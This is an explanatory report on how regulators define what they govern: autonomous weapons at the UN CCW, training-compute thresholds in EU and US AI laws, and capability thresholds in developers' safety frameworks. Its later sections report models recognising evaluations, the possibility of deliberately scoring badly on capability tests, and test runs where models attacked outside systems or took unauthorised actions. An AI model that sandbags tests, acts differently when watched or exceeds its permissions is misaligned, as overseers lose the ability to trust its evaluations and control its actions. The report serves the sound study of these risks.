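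The group's 2026 characterisation is much closer to the American definition. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes it as covering "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target with fatal results while no human operator intervenes. In a session transcribed by the United Nations, the chair recorded the group's understanding that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. It covers a weapon that chooses for itself within a class of targets, and so includes the tank-hunting munition. The chair distinguished such a class from a specific group of targets that military personnel have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. The text therefore appears to exclude the attack on the chosen column, as the American directive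 does.

Governments can choose a definition to suit its consequences. In the United States, classifying a weapon as autonomous usually means that senior officials must review it before the armed forces develop and field it, so a broad definition restricts them little. China's list of five characteristics describes what it would be willing to ban. In April 2018 it said it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on their development. No known weapon has all five characteristics, and a commander would have little use for one that nobody could stop and that attacked regardless of the target. Humanitarian law already prohibits indiscriminate weapons. Under its own definition, China could therefore have accepted the ban without giving up any weapon it had. France used a similarly narrow definition in a 2016 paper, describing these weapons as having no link at all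 to the military chain of command and saying they did not yet exist.

Governments can have honest reasons for preferring a narrow definition. Navies have relied for decades on guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would react too slowly, and a ban that used the American definition would cover many of them. But if no existing weapon meets the definition, a ban gives governments credit for restraint they have not shown. A treaty that restricted only AI better than humans at every task would be just as easy to sign until such a system was close to being built.

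### What the new wording leaves open

In December 2025 the group's *Rolling text* on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS, 2025) still described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components. By September the group had replaced this with components "operating together". The chair said the meaning was the same and the new words avoided terms delegations might understand differently.

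Writing for EJIL: Talk!, the international lawyer Aurel Sari doubts this. A missile battery may receive data from a military weather station but can fire without it, so the two are not functionally integrated, though they might still be "operating together". The problem is greater in a modern network, where one sensor detects a target, software elsewhere confirms it and whichever launcher is nearest fires. The components can change from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to say in advance what the "weapon system" consists of. Because the text depends on capability, a sensor might count as part of a weapon merely because it could contribute to an attack, and a state might then have to review its legality on that basis.

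The characterisation may also exclude software that recommends targets for an officer to approve, which worries people for similar reasons. Armies already use such software, as Israel has reportedly done in Gaza. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, observes that the rolling text would not cover these decision-support systems. An officer who approves each recommendation after a few seconds has technically intervened, but may exercise less judgement than a crew that carefully limits where a loitering munition can fly.

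### Whether the definition has to come first

Some states and analysts have argued that negotiators cannot write rules for a weapon until they know what it is. Russia said in 2017 that the lack of working examples was the main problem in discussing autonomous weapons. The argument has some merit, since a navy cannot judge a proposed ban without knowing whether it covers the guns that defend its ships. *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) lists the definition as one of the main remaining disagreements, along with how to ensure human control.

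Other governments were ready to negotiate before the wording was final. In September 2025 Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the unfinished rolling text was a "sufficient basis for negotiations". A year later, more than 70 had taken this position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Austria argued that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not resolve the remaining issues. Supporters of this view can cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which never defines a nuclear weapon, but their best precedent is the ban on cluster munitions.

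Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. In February 2007, 46 governments meeting in Oslo promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 banning cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". They did not say which ones those were, and some governments wanted to exempt bombs with low failure rates or self-destruct devices. The draft that went to the final conference in Dublin still had a blank where further exemptions might go.

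The negotiators settled the definition in May 2008. The Convention on Cluster Munitions covers conventional munitions designed to release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It exempts a weapon with fewer than ten submunitions if each weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic mechanisms to destroy and deactivate itself. This exemption allowed Germany, for example, to keep an artillery shell that releases two submunitions, each of which searches for an armoured vehicle. The negotiators could judge proposed exemptions against the purpose in the Oslo declaration by asking whether a weapon would spread over a wide area or leave unexploded bombs behind.

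The cluster munitions precedent shows that negotiation can produce a definition, but the Oslo governments had advantages that the CCW lacks. Cluster munitions had existed for decades, so delegates could examine casualties and failure rates. The United States, Russia and China, which have never joined the treaty, stayed out of the talks and so could not delay them or demand exemptions. The nuclear precedent is weaker, because inspectors can measure plutonium without a definition of the bomb. Autonomous weapons have no comparable ingredient, and a software update may be enough to make a remotely piloted drone autonomous.

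Still, the governments that want to define the weapon during negotiations have the better argument, because how broad a definition a state can accept depends on what the treaty will require. A navy that would reject a ban covering its missile defences might readily agree to test them. If negotiators settle the definition first, they have to guess at its consequences, and cautious governments will assume the worst.

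### Control as the dividing line

The group's draft partly avoids the problem through what diplomats call a two-tier approach. It prohibits some uses of autonomous weapons and regulates the rest, so a weapon can meet the characterisation without being illegal. The December 2025 text prohibits using a weapon if its effects cannot be "anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. For other weapons, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". For instance, commanders should limit the types of target, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself.

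The tank-hunting munition could fall into either tier. If a crew launches it for an hour over open desert where only enemy armour is moving, they can foresee fairly well what it will hit. If they send many of them over a city for a day, they cannot know who will be standing near the tanks, or what else might resemble a tank. The legal difference lies in how people use the weapon and what limits they set, and the technology may be identical. This makes a broad characterisation more acceptable to governments, because they do not have to give up everything it covers.

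However, the meaning of "control" is now disputed too. The American directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants "meaningful human control". Russia told a meeting in September 2026 that each state should decide for itself what form control takes, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Türkiye stated for the record that the draft creates no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and does not require constant direct control. The United States and China have also endorsed human control in their own talks, but only in general terms. A state could therefore accept the principle and continue as before. Other governments would find it hard to prove that it was not complying, since they might capture a munition but would rarely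 know what limits its crew had set.

The prohibitions are also close to existing law, because a weapon that nobody can use lawfully is already unlawful to use, whether or not it is autonomous. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) describes the draft characterisation as "workable and principled" but calls for two firmer limits. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, as an earlier draft had done. This would rule out targeting a civilian bus, which becomes a lawful target while it carries troops but may be full of civilians again by the time a munition finds it. Both limits depend on the type of target, which drafters can specify much more precisely than a degree of control.

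### Definition, consensus and opposition

The definition did slow the group down. The group was still changing the wording in its last week, and Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. The Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare* also notes differing understandings of "human control", "intervention" and "lethality". But some of this disagreement was about policy, since a state that wants to keep a weapon has a reason to prefer a definition that leaves it out.

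The events of 2026 suggest that the definition was not the main obstacle. All 128 parties accepted a characterisation in September, but eleven weeks later they could not agree to negotiate a treaty. Russia still saw no convincing case for new restrictions and believed that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm done in war. The United States preferred voluntary norms. A better definition would not address either position. The September agreement may have been possible because so little depended on it. Türkiye accepted the characterisation on the understanding that it was only descriptive, and said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

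Because the talks require consensus, this opposition amounted to a veto. JURIST reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. 156 states had also backed a 2025 UN General Assembly resolution that looked towards future negotiations (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). Ethik und Militär's *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* blames a small group of highly militarised states for using the consensus rule to dilute reports and block progress.

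The rule does not always prevent agreement, though. In 1995 the CCW's members banned lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness before any army had used them widely. The United States had dropped its opposition shortly beforehand, and no major power was willing to block the ban to keep the weapon. Autonomous weapons are far more valuable than blinding lasers to the countries that can build them.

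Supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW and negotiate elsewhere without a veto, as the Oslo governments did. They could probably agree on a definition within a couple of years. But Russia has called discussions in other forums counterproductive, and the resulting treaty might bind few of the countries furthest ahead in developing the weapons.

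## Laws that identify frontier models by training computation

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and developers know roughly how many before they start. Several laws use this number to decide which models face extra duties, so legislators have regulated frontier models without first agreeing on what makes AI advanced. Autonomous weapons have no comparable quantity that inspectors can count.

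### How to estimate the computation

A language model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It is trained on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more per parameter to calculate how to adjust them. Total training computation is therefore roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

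The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, gives the same figure. This model's training computation is almost four times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP but well below California's threshold of 10²⁶.

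Some newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count when calculating training computation. A model that used 40 billion of its trillion parameters would need about a tenth as much computation per token as Llama.

The other method calculates training computation from the hardware used. Suppose a company runs 16,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and achieves 40% of that speed in practice. It would reach 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in about 69 days. An outsider who knew the number of chips and days but not the efficiency would be much less certain of the total, because efficiency commonly varies between about 20% and 60%.

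Many companies publish none of these details. Epoch AI then estimates the computation from a model's test scores, and its estimates differ from the known figures by a factor of 2.2 on average. Errors of this size matter when a model is near a threshold. Epoch AI's range for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, was 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, which includes California's threshold. By mid-2025 it had identified 33 models above the European threshold and another 22 that it could not rule out. A foreign government may be unable to calculate a model's training computation, though the developer can do so easily.

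### The rules in late 2026

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has these capabilities, but a provider can contest this with evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

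A model below the computation threshold can still be covered. Article 51, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, lets the European Commission designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. An annex lists the criteria, which include the size of the model and its training data, its test results, and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. Designation resembles the UN's practice of listing people for sanctions, but no government can veto a designation, and a designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

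The European Commission can also change the threshold without a new law to ensure that it "continues to single out the most advanced models" (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, 2024). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that by late November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

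*California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer and must publish a report when releasing it and notify the state of critical safety incidents. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a safety framework, a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks.

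California's law has no equivalent of the EU's rebuttal or designation, so coverage depends on whether a model's training computation exceeds 10²⁶ operations, not on how dangerous the model is. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed". From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

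Other American lawmakers have copied the definition. New York's RAISE Act originally applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train and to smaller models distilled from them (trained to imitate them). In March 2026 the state replaced these provisions with California's language, according to Maldonado in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Illinois's SB 315 and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives, use the same threshold. Legislators can evidently share a definition while disagreeing about what duties should follow from it, since Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

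Maldonado objects that the 10²⁶ threshold has no strong technical basis. President Biden's executive order introduced it in 2023, before any model on the market had crossed it. The criticism is fair if the threshold is treated as a measure of danger, but sharing one number still spares companies from working out several definitions.

The tenfold difference between the European and American thresholds also affects which countries' companies have duties. Epoch AI estimates that training Mistral Large 2 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold. But *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates that put no Mistral model above California's threshold in July 2026. A treaty that adopted the American threshold would at that time have placed duties on American developers but not on Mistral,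 France's leading developer.

China's main rules on generative AI, the interim measures of 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China, regardless of how much computation was used to train the model. A provider must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. This is a functional test based on social effects. A laboratory that trained an enormous model only for internal research would fall outside the measures, although California law would classify it as a frontier developer.

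Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China, and found that 15 of their 20 binding instruments on general-purpose AI did not define it. Only the EU and South Korea combined a written description with a capability test and a power to designate models. Schwab and colleagues consider the missing definitions a weakness. But most of the prohibitions they found concern what people do with a system, such as making fake sexual images, and a court can apply those without deciding what kind of model made the images. A definition matters more for duties that begin before anyone has misused the model, because the developer needs to know whether they apply to it.

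### How the thresholds have aged

The first model known to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, which was released in February 2025 and trained with an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its less likely scenarios ranged from 10 to 80 models for 2027 and from about 60 to 530 for 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

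The number of models a regulator faces could be even higher. Epoch AI counts each training run once, even if a company later builds several versions on it, but a law might treat each substantially changed version as a new model.

On the other hand, the institute assumed that the largest training run would keep growing about 4.6-fold each year, and there is little public evidence for this. In July 2026 the largest run Epoch AI knew of was still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, barely above Grok 3. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4's initial training used more data than any earlier model's, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Companies had put much of their computing power into experiments to find better training methods. Some may well have done larger runs without disclosing them, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that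 Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year.

Better training methods cause the opposite problem, because a given ability takes less computation each year. Published estimates of the improvement range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. At those rates, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ after seventeen months to four years. A model could then have all the abilities that worried California's legislators in 2025 but be trained with a tenth of the computation in their definition.

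Distillation speeds this up. A company can train a large model, use its answers to teach a small one, and obtain much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. The small model may be far below the threshold, and it is unclear how much computation a regulator should attribute to it, because generating the large model's answers also took computing power. New York's original provision on distilled models addressed this problem, but the state dropped it when it adopted California's text.

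Companies can also improve results by using more computation when a model answers a question, which doesn't count as training. "Reasoning" models work through many intermediate steps before replying, and a developer can let the same model work for a minute or an hour on a difficult problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses pre-training, the initial run on a large body of text, as an example of a proxy going wrong, because reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use have since become more important. California's definition includes reinforcement learning but not computation at the time of use.

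These trends call for opposite changes to the threshold. Legislators should raise it if they worry that too many models will cross it, but lower it as training becomes more efficient if they want to keep covering a fixed level of danger. The AI Act tells the Commission to take account of both "algorithmic improvements" and "increased hardware efficiency", but the first is a reason to lower the threshold and the second, which makes large runs cheaper, is a reason to raise it. The Commission cannot choose between them on technical grounds alone, because the choice depends on whether the law is meant to cover the newest models or dangerous ones.

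An early version of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any other model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much computation in 2024. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the second clause would have kept the law from missing efficient models. The clause resembles the one for future weapons in the UN's 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction, but has a better point of comparison. But no model was known to have passed 10²⁶ operations in 2024, so a developer would have had to compare its model with one that nobody had seen. The final bill dropped the clause and added a minimum training cost of $100 million, which would have excluded more models as computing became cheaper.

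### Why legislators still use the number

After his veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani, Singer and colleagues compare thresholds by how early a developer can tell whether a model meets them, how easy they are to measure, and whether outsiders can check the measurement. Training computation does well on timing because developers have to estimate it when they budget for a training run. Test results are available only after training, and the number of users only after release. If a law requires precautions during training, such as protecting the model from theft, the developer has to know beforehand that the law applies.

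Training computation is also fairly easy to measure, and outsiders can sometimes verify it. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long. This is an important advantage over a threshold that only the developer can assess. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier New York law on automated hiring tools. The law let employers decide whether it applied to them, and few reported that it did.

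Training computation is still much harder to verify than plutonium. An inspector who obtained a finished model could count its parameters, but could not easily tell how many tokens it had trained on. A developer that owned its data centres could also split a run between several sites or misstate what its chips had done. Training computation is easy to check only if the inspector can see the company's records or someone else supplies the chips.

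Bommasani and colleagues conclude that computation should not be used alone and works best, if at all, as an inexpensive first filter to find models that deserve closer scrutiny. The EU's law comes close to this. Officials can examine a model above 10²⁵ operations and exempt it from the extra duties, or designate a model below that threshold, so they can correct the threshold's errors. The American state laws use a computation threshold without this individual review. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations could stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵ and avoid the law entirely, with very little loss in the model's ability.

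A drawback of the European approach is that companies can no longer determine whether a model is covered with one calculation. A small developer with an unusually capable model may not know whether the Commission will designate it. That uncertainty seems acceptable where one trusted authority makes the decision and courts can review it. Rival governments would find it harder to accept, because each could suspect the other of designating competitors' models.

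### Defining the frontier by comparison

Another solution is to let the threshold move automatically with the best models. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. Epoch AI defines it as a model whose training computation ranked in the top five when it was released.

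These definitions don't need a new number each year, and they include efficient models if they compare models by performance. A margin of a year also keeps close competitors in the category, whereas the Seoul wording, read strictly, excludes them. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index of general ability for about a year after March 2023, but no later model has led for much more than three months. Without a margin, companies would therefore enter and leave the category several times a year.

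However, a developer cannot know before training how good its rivals' models will be, so this definition does not give the early notice that makes computation attractive. The category also depends on the pace of progress. If progress stalled for two years, a model slightly worse than the leader might only match a score first achieved more than two years earlier, and would no longer count as frontier despite being almost as capable. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that a model trained on specialised data could be dangerous in one field and still score poorly on general tests.

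Like the Seoul wording, these definitions drop older models that are still dangerous and may by then be cheaper and more widely available. A comparative definition is useful for deciding where to look for new dangers, because people understand the newest models least, but it is a poor basis for deciding when to stop protecting against old ones. A Third Way memo, *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), argues for a threshold that officials can adjust as models improve and a power to designate models by capability, which would at least let them keep an older model under the rules.

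### Regulating companies instead of models

All these definitions require someone to decide where one model ends and the next begins, which is increasingly difficult when companies continuously retrain, distil and combine models. A law could avoid this problem by applying to the company and everything it develops. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole organisations because risks from a company's security or internal use of AI can lead to harm even if it never releases the model. Schwab and colleagues cite nineteen cases, disclosed by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people across ten test runs. A rule that applied only once a model went on sale would not cover such tests.

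The difficulty is choosing which companies to cover. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures such as the number of employees. Important AI developers can be small, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed, while a large bank or carmaker merely experimenting with AI would be covered. Their argument is convincing against headcount but weaker against an industry-specific measure, such as annual spending on AI research and computing. It is also harder for a company to stay below a spending threshold than a training-computation threshold by dividing its work among several models.

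California's revenue test spares small firms the cost of a safety framework, but revenue is a general measure that indicates little about risk. A new company with several billion dollars from investors and no customers could train one of the world's most powerful models. It would count as a frontier developer and have to report serious incidents, but it would not have to write a safety framework until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

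## Capability thresholds: judging AI by what it can do

Governments worry about what a model can do, and training computation is a proxy for that. A capability threshold tries to address capability directly. Whoever sets the threshold names a harm, describes an ability that would make it more likely, tests models for that ability, and attaches duties to any model that has it. The threshold can therefore cover the efficient models that compute thresholds miss.

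A few companies used this method before governments took it up. Anthropic published its first policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. The voluntary commitments that companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 made the method common. Each signatory promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. But each company could choose its own thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks later served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

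### One threshold from start to finish

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July sets a threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it in an attack with "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

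Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they measure parts of this ability instead of testing it directly. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use Claude, Anthropic's AI, with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial at the other six companies it examined.

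Suppose the first group averages 25 points out of 100 and the second 60. The model has apparently helped, but somebody still has to decide whether a 35-point gain on paper amounts to significant help in making a real weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill. With such small groups, one or two unusually able people could change the result.

Anthropic also used expert questioning, virology tasks and other tests. According to its *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it applied the stricter safeguards. These "ASL-3 protections" include classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests and answers), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and security against model theft. In July 2026 Anthropic applied the same protections to Claude Opus 5.

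A company can correctly judge whether a model meets a capability threshold and still fail to carry out the duties that the threshold triggers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers an eleven-month lapse, described in Anthropic's own August 2026 risk report, that no test of the model's abilities would have revealed.

The duties have also become less absolute. GovAI notes that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready in time. Since February 2026, the company has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. This concern is reasonable, but the same test result may now lead to different duties depending on what competitors are doing. Anthropic suggests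 that third parties should ultimately decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

### How much help is "significant"?

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compared six companies' frameworks and found slight variations on one idea, that a model should not significantly help people with limited scientific expertise create biological threats. The table compares three of those 2025 versions with the 2026 wording from Anthropic and from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

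| Framework | Whom the model helps | How much it helps | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with a basic technical background | "significantly help" | Not specified |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Novices with a basic relevant background | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 |
| Amazon, 2025 | People who are not experts in the subject | "material uplift", enough to produce and deploy a weapon reliably | Other publicly available research or tools |
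| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Actors with few resources | "significantly assist", with a substantial increase in ability to cause mass casualties | Not specified |
| Microsoft, 2025 (highest level) | Low-skilled actors | "significantly lowers the barriers" | Not specified |

The baseline in the last column can affect whether a model crosses the threshold. If testers compare each model with the tools already available, including last year's models, each new model may add only a little. After ten such steps, a novice could do something very dangerous even though no single model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI avoids this by comparing models with the tools available in a fixed year, before modern chatbots. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that a fixed baseline may become too inflexible, and it is increasingly hard to give a control group the internet as it was in 2021.

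None of the companies puts a number on "significant", "meaningful" or "material". AI Lab Watch's critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that OpenAI's threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. OpenAI kept that wording in 2026.

Companies can follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code covers the risk that a model will significantly lower the barriers to making these weapons, but it asks each company to define its own measurable tiers of capability. California's law likewise holds large developers to safety frameworks that they write themselves. A regulator can therefore act against a company that ignores its own threshold, but will find it harder to object that the threshold was too high.

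For now, the companies also decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision and then inform the board. They need the board's approval only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. OpenAI describes its decision as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI's leaders, recommends what safeguards to require.

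Companies can also reword a threshold as their models approach it. In 2025, Anthropic's higher threshold covered models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Since May 2026, the equivalent threshold has covered models that could replace one of the few hundred specialists able to develop a new weapon as destructive as Covid-19. Anthropic (2026) says this better tracks the threat it is concerned about. TheZvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new version leaves out other ways a model could help.

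The difference may affect how a model is classified. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* places the company's Mythos 5 model below the higher threshold, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It adds that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That finding might well have put Mythos 5 over the threshold under Anthropic's 2025 wording. In September 2026 Anthropic also placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold, "with some uncertainty".

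### What 166 experts thought

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts how thresholds should work. Of the 379 people invited, mostly from a network run by the OECD, 166 took part in September and October 2024. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (an average of 1.56) and least that AI companies alone should set them (−1.43). They did not want governments to set them alone either (−0.42) and preferred panels that include companies, governments, academics and civil society (1.08). They supported capability thresholds (1.13) much more strongly than thresholds for training computation (0.28), but agreed that the limitations of existing tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate (1.21).

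People who worked for private companies were less worried about the tests, averaging 0.67 against 1.46 for everyone else. They were also less supportive of requiring companies to notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33).

The survey probably overstates support for thresholds in general, because respondents were never asked whether thresholds are a good idea. Only 116 people finished it, and nearly a third of respondents lived in the United States. But the gap between the experts' preferences and current practice is too large for these faults to explain. Companies still write the thresholds and judge their own models, although the experts' second-strongest point of agreement was that conflicts of interest can affect the process (1.54).

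### Whether a test score can carry legal weight

If a law attached duties to a test result, developers and regulators would need to agree on the score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how difficult that can be. OpenAI gave the model four written tests of laboratory troubleshooting, each with a passing score based on human experts' results. One test had 60 multiple-choice questions and a passing score of 80%. Astra scored 63% if its refusals to answer counted as failures, but 90% if they counted as successes.

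OpenAI counts refusals as successes, because a model that refuses may well know the answer and a determined user may get it to cooperate. This is a sensible precaution, but it also credits the model for questions it could not have answered. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra independently, excludes refused questions. On a virology test that both organisations used, these methods produced scores of 56%, 58% and 63%. All were far above the line of 31%, so the choice of method did not change whether the model crossed it on this test.

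Astra passed three of the four tests. On the other, which covered published laboratory procedures, it scored at most 45%, below the 54% threshold. OpenAI treated the model as able to help novices create known threats, but noted that laboratory studies with real people might eventually change that conclusion. A law would have to specify what happens when the tests disagree.

Capability thresholds are partly a matter of opinion. In one test for OpenAI's higher biological threshold, the model must predict how mutations affect a protein. OpenAI chose a passing score of 0.60 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and said that setting the score was difficult. Astra scored 0.40, so it would have passed if OpenAI had chosen 0.35.

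Scores also depend on how hard the testers try. In one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, a model gets full credit for a task if any of five attempts fully succeeds. A model with a one-in-five chance of success on each attempt would pass 67% of tasks under this rule but only 20% with a single attempt. Testers can miss abilities by accident. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had omitted basic techniques such as letting the model reason in steps or choosing the best of several answers. OpenAI therefore treats a test result as a lower bound on what people might get a model to do.

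#### When tests become too easy

A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. Astra scored 100% on the same cybersecurity test even at the lowest effort level. Part of the score may have come from memory, since in one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used another that it remembered. OpenAI also suspects that two of the biological tests Astra passed are saturated or nearly so.

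Saturated tests can still show that a model has reached a certain level, but they cannot rule out that it has reached the next one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes how Anthropic judged whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of the company's junior researchers. Most of the relevant tests were saturated, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. In February 2026, it acknowledged that ruling out that the model had reached this threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

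Biology has a similar problem. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* observes that Anthropic based most of its judgement about novel weapons on the findings of people who worked with the model, who found that it lacked strategic judgement and expert-level ideas. Such tests are probably more realistic than multiple-choice questions, but they are slow and hard for another government to repeat.

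#### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested whether Astra would deceive or sabotage its users. The model's written reasoning showed awareness that it was being evaluated in 41% of samples at a high level of effort and 51% at the highest level, compared with 28% for an earlier model, GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that low rates of bad behaviour in these tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way. Similarly, a model might recognise a test for a capability threshold and deliberately score badly.

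Small changes to the instructions can matter as much. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. When the instructions did not mention the internet, the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it attacked them in 2 of 500. The institute could not tell how far the attacks resulted from the model treating the exercise as a likely simulation.

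The evidence suggests that high scores deserve more legal weight than low ones. A model that solves new problems has demonstrated the ability to do so, whereas a low score may reflect refusals, poor testing technique or a model that was not trying. Test results are therefore a reasonable basis for imposing precautions but a poor one for granting exemptions. The EU's AI Act has this problem because it lets developers use test results to contest its computation threshold.

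### How developers and governments respond

The most important response has been to tighten safeguards when a developer cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and announced its release with stronger safeguards.

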